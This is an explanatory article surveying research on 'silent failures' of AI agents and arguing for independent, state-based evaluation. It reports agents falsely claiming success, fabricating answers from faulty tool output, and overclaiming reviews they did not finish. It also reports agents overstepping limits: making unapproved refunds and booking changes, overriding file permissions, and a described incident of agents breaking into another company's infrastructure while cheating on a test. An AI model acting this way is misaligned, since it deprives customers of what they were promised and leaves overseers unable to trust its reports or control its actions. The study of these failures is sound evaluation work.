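# Silent failure of AI agents and the case for independent evaluation

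## What a silent failure is and how it is counted

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps by calling tools, together with the software that runs it. Businesses use agents to write code, answer customers, query databases and operate desktop programs. An agent may work for a long time before a person looks at the result, and it usually finishes with a short report. A *silent failure* is a run in which the agent did not accomplish the task but claims that it did, or gives no sign of trouble. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) gives the example of an airline's agent that tells a customer it has updated the reservation and refunded $686, while the airline's database has no record of it. A crash would have prompted someone to investigate, but in this case the customer believes the matter is closed and never receives the refund.

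The developer (the company that builds the agent and offers it to others) has its own tests. How silent failures are defined and counted partly determines whether those tests are enough or whether outside evaluators (people or organizations that are not part of the developer) should do some of the testing.

### What happens in a run

A run begins with a goal in ordinary language, such as an instruction to count the orders above a certain amount from one region and write the number to a file. The harness, the software around the model, passes the model this goal and a list of tools. The model replies with a tool call, which is text that names a tool and supplies its inputs. The harness executes the call and adds the result to the text that the model receives next. These steps repeat until the model writes a final report or the harness reaches a limit. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*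 (Roig, 2025) examined a benchmark in which the model had 29 tools and could make one call per round for up to 20 rounds.

A conventional program that needs a missing file usually stops. The operating system returns an error, the program exits with a code that signals failure, and whatever started the program can react. Such programs can also compute wrong answers without reporting an error, but a programmer fixed their steps in advance, and a broken step tends to stop the run. An agent has no such fixed steps. The model receives an error message as more text and continues, perhaps by trying again or answering anyway. Once the final report arrives, the harness treats the run as finished, whatever the report contains.

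Often there is no error message. Roig read 900 runs by hand, and in one pattern he found in the database tasks, the model wrote an essentially correct query but guessed the value to filter on, using "SW" for the region without looking up which values the table contained. The query returned zero, which was wrong, and the model never checked it. The database and the harness had both worked correctly. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) treats silent failure as a property of the whole chain of agent, connecting software and tool, because the tool is not always at fault.

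### Sorting the runs

Classifying a run requires the environment's final state (the actual contents of the files, databases or web pages the agent worked on) and the agent's report.

| Environment state | Agent claims success or gives no sign of trouble | Agent reports failure | Run stops with no report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task done | Success | Success reported as failure | Unreported success |
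| Task not done | Silent failure | Honest failure | Unconcluded failure |

The right-hand column is harder to interpret than one might expect. One of Roig's runs began with a tool call that lacked a closing brace. The harness returned an error, and the model tried 19 more times without recovering before it ran out of rounds. This failure was hardly silent, because the harness recorded that the run hit the limit and nobody received an answer. Some other interrupted runs had done the work. *Harness or Model?* (2026), a comparison of coding agents, graded the code left by runs that hit its 1,200-second time limit, and 22 of 81 passed.

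In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark to measure this gap in agents that move through simulated houses. In their example, an agent switches on a lamp as instructed but then keeps navigating. Most benchmarks would record the same failure if the lamp had stayed off. They give each run two scores. *W* is 1 if the world satisfies the goal at the end, and *B* is 1 only if the agent has also ended the run with a report that matches the world. The average of *W* − *B* over all runs is the share in which the agent reached the goal without reporting it correctly. Two models reached the goal almost equally often, in 40.4% and 39.9% of runs, but their average *B* scores differed by 19.7 percentage points.

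Studies differ in how they count runs that end without a conclusion. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) counts a run without an answer as an honest failure. Advani excluded 3,120 runs on one benchmark because the agent had recorded no status. *Experience Rot* (2026) keeps such runs in the total and counts them as not reporting success. All three choices are defensible, and each affects the resulting percentage.

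Counting silent failures also requires deciding what an agent's report claims. This is easy when the agent must write "success" or "fail" in a status field, as on one of Advani's two benchmarks. On the other, which simulates customer service, he had to search the closing messages for phrases. He counted wording such as "successfully" or "all set" as a completion claim, and "I cannot" or a transfer to a human as an admission of failure. Of 1,730 failed runs, 616 matched only the criteria for completion claims, 753 matched only those for admissions, and 361 matched both or neither. The silent share is therefore 36% if the ambiguous runs stay in the total, 45% if one drops them, and 56% if one counts them all as silent. Advani also compared 200 labels with human judgement and found 91.5% agreement, but he drew that sample from the clear cases, so the check does not cover the 361 ambiguous runs.

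### Lying, and acting outside the task

Counting silent failures does not require judging what the agent intended. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) takes the same approach to a closely related behaviour. It defines overclaiming as reporting work in the final response that the agent's own transcript shows it did not do, and it draws no inference about intent. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that operates desktop programs and found no evidence of strategic deception, although 64 of the agent's 71 failed runs ended with a claim of success. An agent that concealed a failure on purpose would still be counted in the same cell of the table as one that misread a screen.

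Overclaiming and silent failure overlap but are not the same. If an agent reads thirty of the forty files it has to review and reports that it read them all, it has overclaimed, even if its conclusions are right. An agent that reads all forty but adds up a column wrongly and confidently reports the total has failed silently, although its account of its actions is true. Smyth and colleagues also distinguish explicit false claims from omissions, in which the agent does not mention a gap. The definition of silent failure needs its second half, about giving no sign of trouble, to cover these omissions.

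Agents can also stay silent about actions that nobody asked for. Smyth and colleagues mention the 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents meant to run in isolation broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on the test they were taking. On a smaller scale, an agent might fix a software bug as instructed and report the fix accurately, but not mention that it used a colleague's password to do so. A check on the bug would correctly pass this run. Detecting the use of the password requires a log of everything the agent did and a rule about what it was allowed to do. The measures below do not cover such cases.

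### Three measures

Take a set of *N* runs, of which *D* fail in one way or another and *F* fail silently. Let *C* be the number of runs that end with a completion claim, and *T* the number of those in which the agent really did accomplish the task. Then:

silent failures per run = *F* / *N*

silent share of failures = *F* / *D*

claim precision = *T* / *C*

In an invented example, an agent succeeds in 800 of 1,000 runs, fails honestly in 120 and fails silently in 80. It claims success in every successful run and every silent failure, 880 runs in total. Its silent failure rate is 8% of runs, its silent share is 40% of failures (80 of 200), and its claim precision is 91% (800 of 880).

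A deployer, an organisation that uses the agent in its own work, can multiply the first figure by its workload to estimate how many hidden errors to expect. The silent share is the proportion of failures that a manager will miss by looking only at the runs the agent reports as failed, which here is 40%. Claim precision shows how far to trust a message reading "done", since about one such message in eleven is false.

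Suppose the developer then releases two further versions.

| Version | Succeed | Fail honestly | Fail silently | Silent failures per run | Silent share of failures | Claim precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 800 | 120 | 80 | 8% | 40% | 91% |
| More capable | 900 | 30 | 70 | 7% | 70% | 93% |
| More cautious | 500 | 440 | 60 | 6% | 12% | 89% |

The more capable version is better on two measures and much worse on the third. It completes many of the tasks on which the original would have reported failure, so most of its remaining failures are silent. The more cautious version has the fewest silent failures and the lowest silent share, but its claims are slightly less reliable than the original's. It also completes 300 fewer tasks. None of the three measures records this directly, so the success rate has to be reported with them.

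Real agents can also rank differently depending on whether silent failures are counted as a share of all runs or of failed runs. Kaynar and colleagues made tools fail on purpose and counted how often agents then stated a wrong answer as fact. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 19.0% of runs and the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B in 25.9%. As a share of each model's failures, however, the figures were about 51% for Haiku and 32% for Llama.

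It is also wrong to assume that an agent claims every success. Kumar and colleagues' desktop agent succeeded in 290 of 361 runs but claimed only 267 of those successes. Its claim precision was therefore 267 of 331, or 81%, and counting all 290 successes would have inflated it. Some of the 23 unclaimed successes are probably refusals, because the benchmark includes 27 impossible tasks and the agent correctly declined 20 of them.

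### Different words, different denominators

Papers rarely use these three names for their figures. Advani uses the term "false success", and his headline rates are shares of failures. Kaynar and colleagues use "fabrication" and divide by all runs with a planned tool fault, including 118 in which the fault never occurred because the agent did not make the call that would trigger it. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) uses almost the same word, but its rate includes cases where the agent invents a reason for withholding a value. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) reports the share of failures among runs that an agent ends with its completion action, which is 100% minus claim precision.

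The phrase "silent failure" has several meanings. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026), it refers to code that passes its tests but is insecure, whether or not an agent made any claim about security. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) uses "silent API failure" for a tool's response that looks successful but does not answer the request. This kind of failure happens during an agent's run, and the agent may still recover from it.

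Figures from different studies can therefore look comparable when they are not. The study of insecure code found silent failures in 170 of 1,030 runs (16.5%), and Kaynar and colleagues found fabrication in 17.3% of theirs, but these are different measures, so their closeness is not evidence of similar failure rates. The denominator matters just as much within a single data set. Smyth and colleagues found an explicit false claim of complete review in 409 runs, which is 35.9% of all their runs but 52.8% of the runs in which the review was incomplete. Readers cannot rank agents, or judge whether the problem is growing, by comparing percentages from different papers. Where researchers publish the full counts, readers can at least recompute the same measure for each.

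### Two kinds of independence

All three measures depend on knowing whether the agent accomplished the task, which has to be checked independently of the agent's report. In the airline example, someone has to look for the refund in the database. A test like this, which reads the environment state after the run and ignores the agent's claim of completion, is called a state check. The log of tool calls provides similarly independent evidence of what the agent did, as opposed to what it achieved, because the harness, not the agent, records it.

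A check can be independent of the agent's account without being independent of the developer, and vice versa. A developer that queries the database after every test run does not rely on the agent's account, but it is still running the check itself. An outside firm that counts the apologies in a thousand closing messages is independent of the developer, but its count relies entirely on what the agent wrote.

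The second kind is still needed even with a good state check, because whoever runs the test also chooses the tasks, decides how to treat ambiguous and unconcluded runs, and picks the measure to publish. The developer of the invented agent could truthfully announce that its more capable version has fewer silent failures and more reliable claims than the original, without mentioning that the share of failures that were silent had risen from 40% to 70%.

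## How faulty tool output becomes a confident wrong answer

Kaynar and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University give the example of an agent that has to report the total revenue in a set of sales records. It calls a tool to read them, and the tool returns only half of the rows. The reply looks like any other successful reply, with well-formed rows, no error message and no note that anything is missing. The agent adds up the amounts and reports 32,000 dollars as the revenue across all rows, when the correct figure is 48,750 dollars.

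In this run, the arithmetic was right and every amount was real, so checking the total against the tool's reply would have revealed no error. Only a separate source, such as a count of the rows in the original data, would have shown that some were missing. The agent could have looked for such a source, but nothing in the reply indicated that it should.

### Making tools fail on purpose

Failures like this are hard to study in ordinary use because there is usually no record of what the tool should have returned. Kaynar and colleagues built a test environment in which they controlled the fault and knew the correct answer. It contained real files, access permissions and databases, a restricted command line, and a local web server that returned prepared data. They wrote 30 tasks, which require a minimum of two to seven tool calls each, and gave every task a second route to the answer so that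 an agent could still succeed after the first failed.

In each faulted run, a program between the agent and its tools waited for a particular call and then triggered one of nine faults. Timeouts, network errors and locked databases resemble brief outages and clear on about half of retries. The other faults persist however often the agent retries. One of these is partial data, the fault in the revenue example, which removes part of a table or rescales the numbers in a web reply while the call still appears to succeed.

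The four agents ran on Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B, two older open models from Meta; Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic; and DeepSeek-V4, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Each agent attempted every suitable combination of task and fault three times, for 525 faulted runs per agent and 2,100 in all. Another AI model then compared each final answer with the correct one. An answer counted as fabricated if it stated a wrong or unsupported result as fact, and as an honest failure if the agent reported that the data were unavailable or gave no result. The 32,000 dollars therefore counts as a fabrication, even though the agent invented nothing.

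AI graders can be unreliable, but the graders here had an answer key. When two other models used the key to grade a sample of the runs, they agreed on 94%. They agreed on only 67% when they instead had to classify the agent's behaviour, for example as a retry loop or a drift away from the goal.

| Agent | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 5.5% | 26.9% |
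| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 18.7% | 48.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 25.9% | 55.2% |
| All four | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% |

DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered almost equally often, but Haiku fabricated more than three times as often as DeepSeek-V4. A buyer who compared only their success rates would see little reason to prefer either model.

### Which faults lead to fabrication

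The results also differ widely by fault. The last column of this table shows the share of failures that were silent, counting fabrications as silent failures. It is calculated from the study's percentages.

| Fault | If the agent repeats the call | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure | Silent share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | Partial again | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% | 63% |
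| Malformed output | Same corruption | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% | 37% |
| Permission denied | Always fails | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% | 16% |
| Timeout | Works half the time | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% | 37% |
| Network error | Works half the time | 58.3% | 13.9% | 27.8% | 33% |
| Login required | Always fails | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% | 20% |
| Program exits with an error | Always fails | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% | 25% |
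| Not found | Always fails | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% | 27% |
| Database locked | Works half the time | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% | 14% |

With partial data, agents stated a wrong answer as fact in 38.3% of runs. This figure probably understates the danger because the total includes runs where the fault changed nothing, for instance when the result had only one row. These made up 84 of the 307 runs where the fault occurred.

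Denying agents access to a file had almost the opposite effect. They rarely completed the task, but they admitted this in 78.1% of runs. Even after this clear refusal, they fabricated an answer in 15.3%. In a side experiment, the researchers let agents change the file's permissions, and DeepSeek's success rate on this fault rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. Outside a test, an agent that overrides an access restriction to finish its task may cause a different problem.

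DeepSeek fabricated least overall, but it still did so in 27.2% of its runs with partial data. Based on the published percentages, those runs account for about 22 of its 29 fabrications. It almost never fabricated after visible errors.

Kaynar and colleagues conclude that how an agent fails depends more on the type of fault than on the model. The difference is clear in their data but modest. The type of fault accounts for about 6% of the variation in fabrication and the model for about 4%, so most of the variation depends on other things, such as the task or chance. A different set of models or faults could change the ranking.

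### Silent ingestion

In runs with persistent faults, agents that kept repeating a failing call fabricated less often than agents that barely retried. Those that repeated a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in 7.0% of runs and failed honestly in 82.2%, while those that repeated it once or not at all fabricated in 20.7%.

Kaynar and colleagues call their explanation *silent ingestion*. The agent accepts faulty output as valid when it first arrives, without repeating the call or mentioning a problem, and then bases its answer on that output. Even if the agent does every later step competently, as in the revenue example, the answer will still be wrong.

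The retry figures are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because a call that returns partial data never visibly fails. Those runs automatically fall into the low-retry group and raise its fabrication rate. The researchers therefore counted how often agents repeated the affected call when its output was partial or malformed. In 554 of 609 such runs, agents repeated it at most once, and 27.8% of those 554 ended in fabrication. The remaining 55 runs are too few to show whether repeating helps. Repeating the call could hardly help by itself, because it would return faulty data again. The agent would have to try another route. When agents were refused access, fabrication stayed between 11% and 15% however often they retried, which suggests that retrying alone does not make an agent more honest.

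A second experiment tested the explanation more directly. In 27 of the tasks, it varied only what the tool returned, keeping the tool, the point of failure and the persistence of the fault the same. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when they received misleading partial data, in 19.8% when they received a valid but empty result, and in 16.0% when the reply stated that the data were unavailable. DeepSeek fabricated in 25% of runs with partial data and in none when told the data were unavailable. For Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest agent, the rates were 37% and 33%. Silent ingestion therefore explains little of Llama's behaviour, since it invented answers almost as often when it had no data to misread.

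*Fabrication After Tool Failure* found an even sharper division between visible and hidden faults. It tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with tools that never returned a usable value. Under a prompt written to resemble those of deployed agents, the model gave no dishonest answers when the tool reported an error. When the tool reported "ok", the model answered dishonestly 45.3% of the time if a redaction mark replaced the value, but only 3.5% of the time if the tool's reply broke off before the value. The 45.3% includes answers that merely passed on the unusable content as if it were the value.

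That last figure seems to conflict with the harm that partial data did in the Carnegie Mellon study. The explanation is probably that truncation is most dangerous when the remaining data are enough to produce an answer of the right form. A model can still compute a total from half a sales table, but if a reply is cut off before the account balance, the model has no balance to report.

Agents catch some hidden faults. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran 1,920 trials with six models and recorded whether each agent treated a tool's result as a problem. Agents did so in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and 58.8% of those with a plausible wrong value, such as a number that was off by 20 to 60% or a list with one item missing. They also did so in 26.8% of comparable trials where the call had worked, so some of the apparent detections were probably coincidental.

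### Reasoning and instructions

If agents fabricate because they accept data too readily, reasoning before they act should help. Kaynar and colleagues repeated their runs with agents that acted without first writing out their reasoning. Fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% overall, and from 38% to 52% with partial data, while correct recovery barely changed, from 45.6% to 45.5%. The added fabrications therefore came from cases where the agents would otherwise have failed honestly. Written reasoning probably helps because it gives the agent a step at which it can note that a result looks incomplete before using it.

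Kraishan's result appears to contradict this. He compared three reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families, and the reasoning models were 9.3 percentage points less likely to treat faulty results as a problem. But the two studies made different comparisons. Kaynar and colleagues removed only the agents' written reasoning. Kraishan's closest equivalent was Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without its reasoning mode, where the difference was 6.2 points and did not hold up in every analysis. His other two pairs consist of separate models, which may differ in more than their reasoning. He also judged whether an agent had noticed a fault by what it wrote after the tool's reply, so a model that recognised a fault without mentioning it would count as having missed it. The two groups recovered about equally often. With only three pairs of models, his result is a reason not to assume that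 a reasoning model is safer, but it does not show that reasoning does harm.

An instruction to be honest had a more limited effect. Kaynar and colleagues added a clause that told agents to report unavailable data and never to make up a value that no tool had returned. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7%, with almost no loss of correct answers. It fell most where the agent had received an explicit error, dropping from 15% to 6% after refusals of access. With partial data, it did not fall (38% before, 40% after).

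The instruction changes what an agent does only when it knows that data are missing. In the revenue example, the agent does not know. It calculated the 32,000 dollars from rows that a tool returned, so it has obeyed the instruction as far as it can tell. A monitor that the same researchers built had a similar weakness, because it mostly compared answers with the tools' output.

Another option is to tell agents to look for faults. Kraishan added a line telling Claude Haiku 4.5, in both modes, to check briefly after every call whether the result was what it expected. Detection of wrong values was essentially unchanged, at 59.6% compared with 60.6% without the line. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* tested a more specific instruction, which listed the conditions that count as failure and required the model to write "OK" or "FAILED" on a status line before its answer. Dishonest answers fell from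 14.10% to 0.87%. The rest of the prompt told the model to answer from the tool's output, and the status line gave it an alternative. But a careful reader could have seen that every faulty reply in that test was unusable. If the fault were harder to see, as in a tidy table with half its contents missing, an agent would probably write "OK".

### Silent faults in real services

All of these percentages come from runs in which researchers had planned a fault. A deployer cannot apply the 17.3% figure to its own workload, because tools in ordinary use may fail less often or in other ways. The web services in the Carnegie Mellon study were also simulated. *RITE* (2026) describes a further weakness in comparisons between agents. Each agent takes its own path through a task, so two agents may meet the same fault at different points and with different histories. *SSCBench* (2026) adds that one agent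 may later come across data that contradict the error, while another never does. If both give the same wrong answer, they receive the same score, even though only one had the evidence to correct it.

Real tools can produce silent faults even when researchers have not introduced them. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* tested 15 public research APIs, which let programs request data from scientific databases and similar services. The researchers sent each API requests that contained plausible mistakes. Eleven of the 15 accepted at least one mistaken request and returned a normal-looking reply that did not answer it, when they should have returned an error.

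| Mistake in the request | What the API did silently | APIs affected |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly wrong name for a filter | Ignored the filter and counted everything | 10 of 15 |
| More records per page than the limit | Returned fewer records than requested | 6 of 14 |
| Typing error in a filter's value | Ignored the filter | 3 of 14 |

The size of the error varied widely. ChEMBL, a database of chemical compounds, returned a count of 2,921,148, which is 691 times the correct count of 4,225. A person who knows the field might well question that number. The API for iNaturalist, which collects sightings of plants and animals, returned 18,185 instead of 11,212, and few people would find that odd. The APIs that returned fewer records than requested are most similar to the case of the half-read sales records.

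Commercial services have the same problem. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested live services from 27 vendors. On one, a search for people with the job level "vp" at companies of a certain size returned 28,417 results, and the same search with "vice_president" returned none. When the size range had a hyphen where the service expected a comma, the service dropped the size filter and returned 160,884 results. None of these replies included an error message. The "vice_president" search returned nothing for the same reason as the query with a guessed region code in Roig's database runs. The agent's term was reasonable, but the service used a different one.

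Li and colleagues found that the risk of a silent failure depends on how a service publishes its rules for requests, not on which vendor runs it. If a rule about permitted values is part of the service's machine-readable description, software can enforce it before a request goes through. Violations of such rules produced an explicit error in all 111 cases. Software cannot enforce rules that appear only as a sentence in the documentation, and violations of those failed silently in 44 of 61 cases. When the documentation gave just one example of a permitted value, twelve models made 88 attempts to find an acceptable value, and all of them failed. When the machine-readable description included the complete list, all 89 attempts succeeded. The researchers disclose that they reached the services through a company with which they are affiliated, so the services were not a random sample.

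A fault can also arise before a command runs. In *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 47,828 command-line calls from production sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Before running them, the tool altered 12.0% of the calls that carried code, long text or certain special characters. When the alteration affected backslashes, the wrong command ran without a reported error in 80.7% of cases. Judgements based on the record of the run attributed 95.1% of the failures to the language model, although the software between the model and the program had caused more than half of them.

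### Noticing a fault and answering anyway

Agents that met these real faults seldom recovered. In *SilentProbe*, 94 runs ended with an empty result that the service should not have returned. The agent tried a different value in 11 of them and never found one that worked. In 41% of the 94 runs, it told the user that no matching records existed. In 12%, it supplied its own figure, such as an estimate of five to seven million engineers that came from the model's training rather than the service. More than half of the answers contained some hedging, which is better than false certainty, but the user still does not learn that the service had misinterpreted the question.

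In the study of research APIs, agents did counting tasks on nine real services, using documentation in which one filter name was slightly wrong. Seven open models reported a wrong count in 89.8% of runs. With accurate documentation they were right in 92.1%, so the tasks were not too hard. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna are considerably stronger than the agents in the Carnegie Mellon study. They were right every time with accurate documentation but wrong in 57.8% of runs with the faulty version, so the problem is not confined to small models. The researchers chose filter names they knew the services would ignore, so these figures apply only once an agent has used such a name.

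Agents may report a faulty result even after being warned about it. On simulated services, the same researchers checked each count for consistency and warned the agent when the check failed. The open models still reported the suspect count in 64.4% of the warned runs. The warning did have some effect, as their stated confidence fell from 1.00 on fault-free runs to 0.43, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) observed similar behaviour in 14 models. Agents adopted false content from web searches in 68.0% of cases. In their written reasoning, they sometimes questioned the content, or even stated the correct answer, before giving the user the false version.

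Agents may give wrong counts partly because they treat a number as the only acceptable answer to a question that asks for one. With a later version of the warning, the open models still gave wrong counts in 70.1% of faulted runs. When the prompt also allowed them to answer that the count could not be determined, this fell to 18.2%, although individual models ranged from 0% to 59%. The same permission without a warning had almost no effect (73.3% wrong, against 74.0% with neither). Among the GPT-5.6 models, the warning alone reduced Sol's wrong answers from 89.4% to 11.3%, but Luna's rose slightly, from 59.0% to 63.2%. These runs took place on the internal platform of Genentech, a biotechnology company whose policy bars the release of the logs, so nobody outside the company can recount the results.

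## How often agents claim success when the task has failed

To estimate how often an agent fails at an ordinary task and then reports success, researchers let it work with unaltered tools and run a state check on the result. Runs with planted faults cannot provide this estimate.

### Customer-service agents

Advani took his 9,876 customer-service runs from the public leaderboard of tau2-bench, a benchmark in which one AI model plays a customer and the agent tries to help. The agent can look up and change records such as bookings or orders, and must follow the company's written rules. The runs cover eight models from late 2025 and early 2026, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

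The silent share is 36% overall, but it differs widely between the benchmark's three domains. The table gives the three measures for each domain, using counts worked out from the study's rounded percentages.

| Domain | Runs | Failed runs | Silent failures per run | Silent share of failures | Claim precision (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 10% | 45% | 89% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 11% | 47% | 88% |
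| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 0.4% | 3% | 99.6% |

The last column is an upper limit. Advani classified the closing messages of failed runs only, so the calculation counts every successful run as ending with a completion claim. Some successful runs probably ended with a refusal, since the rules forbid some of what customers ask for, and each of those lowers the true figure. Even with every successful run counted as a true claim, about one completion claim in nine was false in the airline and retail domains. AI graders that read the same transcripts were poor at telling runs with false claims from successful ones.

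The share of failures that were silent varied as widely across models as across domains. It was 13% for GPT-5.2, between 30% and 35% for the two Claude models, between 40% and 50% for the Gemini models and GLM-5, and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a reasoning model from Alibaba. These are shares of each model's failures rather than of all its tasks, so they do not show which model misled the most customers.

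Advani read the Qwen model's reasoning and found that it tended to explain why an action should have worked, without checking the records. The model then told the customer that the action had worked. By contrast, Kaynar and colleagues had found that agents fabricated less when they wrote out their reasoning. The two results are compatible if reasoning helps only when the model uses it to examine what a tool returned. The evidence about Qwen is weak, however. Its reasoning in silent failures averaged 1,274 characters, compared with 486 for the other models, but Qwen may write more even when it succeeds.

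### Why telecom looks different

Telecom agents failed in 11% of runs and airline agents in 22%. Silent failures account for nearly all of the difference, since honest failures made up between 8% and 9% of runs in both domains.

Advani suggests this is because the customer in the telecom tasks can check the agent's claims. In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent can change the records, and the simulated customer has to rely on the agent's report of the result. The telecom tasks involve fixing a device, and the simulated customer can see whether it works. If the agent says the connection is back when it is not, the customer can object, and the agent gets another chance to fix the problem or admit that it cannot.

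The mechanism is plausible, but this comparison cannot establish it. Only telecom had a customer who could see the result, and it also differs from the other two domains in its tasks, tools and rules. It contributed just 15 silent failures. The labelling may also explain some of the difference, because the phrases Advani searched for mostly concern refunds, bookings, orders and cancellations. If an agent wrongly told a customer that her mobile data was working again, its message might match none of these phrases, and the run would then count as ambiguous. Counting every ambiguous telecom run as silent would raise the share from 3% to 21%, still less than half the airline figure, so the labelling probably explains only part of the difference. A proper test would give agents the same tasks twice, once with a customer who can see the result and once with a customer who cannot.

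### Agents that record their own status

Only one of Advani's benchmarks, AppWorld, has a status field. In AppWorld, agents write code to operate simulated email, calendar, payment, music and shopping apps. Of the 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status, 1,425 (75.8%) had the status "success".

The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder, all from 2023 or 2024, so the percentage is a poor guide to current agents. In the two agent designs that Advani analysed, agents recorded success 2,014 times, but only 589 of those claims (29%) were true. Another 1,042 runs in these designs stopped without a status. Counting them all as failures lowers the silent share from 76% to about 49%.

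Advani left out two further designs because their agents never recorded a failure in 2,602 finished runs. That makes sense for his purpose, since a status that never varies can't be used to measure how well an agent assesses its own work. But those designs would matter a great deal to a deployer who relied on the status field. Agents in the other two designs recorded 454 failures, so the software around the model evidently helps determine whether an agent reports any failures at all.

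In silent failures on AppWorld, the agent often fetched information several times, such as a list of payments or saved songs, and then recorded success without having changed anything. In honest failures, the agent more often tried repeatedly to make the same change, such as placing an order, which presumably made the obstacle harder to overlook. Advani found these patterns by training a simple classifier to separate the two groups, and some of them may only reflect which app the agent was using. In Spotify tasks, which mostly involve reading, 94.5% of failures were silent, compared with 65.2% in Amazon tasks, where the agent has to place orders and make payments.

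The share of failures that were silent also fell as tasks became harder, from 88.2% at the easiest level to 70.1% at the hardest. This does not mean easy tasks are riskier, because the figure covers only failures, and agents presumably fail less often on easy tasks. Agents that failed silently on easy tasks had made 23 calls on average, compared with 37 for those that failed honestly, which suggests that the silent group stopped too early.

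### Changes that break the rules

An agent can also fail by doing exactly what the customer asked. Suppose a customer asks to cancel a ticket that the airline's rules do not allow her to cancel. The cancellation tool checks that the booking exists but not whether the rules allow it to be cancelled. If the agent overlooks the rule, the tool cancels the booking without an error, and the agent can report that the booking is cancelled.

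Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, studied such cases in the airline tasks of tau2-bench. They ran each of the 50 tasks five times with GPT-4o mini, a small and now old OpenAI model, which failed in 176 of the 250 runs. In 78% of the failures, the final records were wrong even though no tool had returned an error.

The 78% is not comparable with Advani's 45% for the same domain, because it depends on whether an error occurred, not on what the agent claimed. An agent that gives up and transfers the customer to a human may leave a necessary change undone without causing an error. Reddy and colleagues would include that run in the 78%, while Advani would count it as an honest failure.

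To find out how much of the damage came from forbidden changes, they placed automatic checks between the agent and its tools. Before each change, the checks read the records and blocked the call if it broke one of four rules. Success rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a second round with 15 new runs per task produced almost the same gain. Nearly all of the gain came from the check on cancellations, which was right all 161 times it blocked a call. The check on baggage was right in 2 of 42 cases. Blocking a forbidden change did not always make the task succeed, because some agents kept trying the same call.

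The retail tools in tau2-bench already block many forbidden changes, and adding a similar set of checks there brought no improvement. Yet the share of failures that are silent in Advani's data is about as high in retail as in the airline domain. Strict tools therefore do not eliminate false claims, because an agent can still return the wrong item or leave half of the request undone without breaking a rule that the tool enforces.

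Reddy and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2, the model with the lowest silent share in Advani's comparison. The checks blocked at least one call in 43 of 250 runs, and the success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%. Reddy and colleagues treat the result as suggestive because they did not repeat this part of the study and some of the blocks may have been mistaken. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a model with a low silent share follows the rules.

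A newer model shows the same behaviour in an example from Microsoft's *The check that catches agent failures can also train them*. A traveller asks to move a $1,450 hotel booking from a suite to a deluxe room, a change that requires a manager's approval. In 15 of 20 attempts, Qwen3.8-27B made the change without approval, refunded money, marked the support ticket as solved and told the traveller that it was done. The message was accurate, so the traveller has no reason to complain, but the failure is hidden from the company because nobody has a reason to check a solved ticket for a missing approval.

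The answer key matters in cases like these, and answer keys contain errors. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* leaves out 24 of the 50 airline tasks in tau2-bench's predecessor because of problems with the grading or the task description. Some of the keys required cancellations that the airline's own rules forbid, so an agent that correctly refused would be marked as failing. If a key contains the wrong passenger details, an agent that completes the task correctly and reports success is counted as a silent failure. Reddy and colleagues used a corrected set of tasks, but any remaining errors of this kind would inflate both their figure and Advani's.

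### Business workflows and newer models

More recent models have been tested in ThinkingBox, an environment that Microsoft built for agents that do office work. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* illustrates the problem with a traveller who asks for a quiet room. The agent finds the booking and says it has added the request, but the field for special requests is still empty, as the traveller discovers on arrival.

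*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 507 such workflows, with 20 attempts at each. The tasks are set in five fictional organisations: an online shop, a travel company, a car insurer, a bank's internal IT desk and a consulting firm's IT and HR desk. An attempt passes only if the agent makes every required change and no others. These are the results for four of the strongest models.

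| Model | Success rate | Workflows passed 20 times out of 20 | Workflows never passed | Workflows with mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 106 | 160 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 45 | 334 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 147 | 129 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 31 | 408 |

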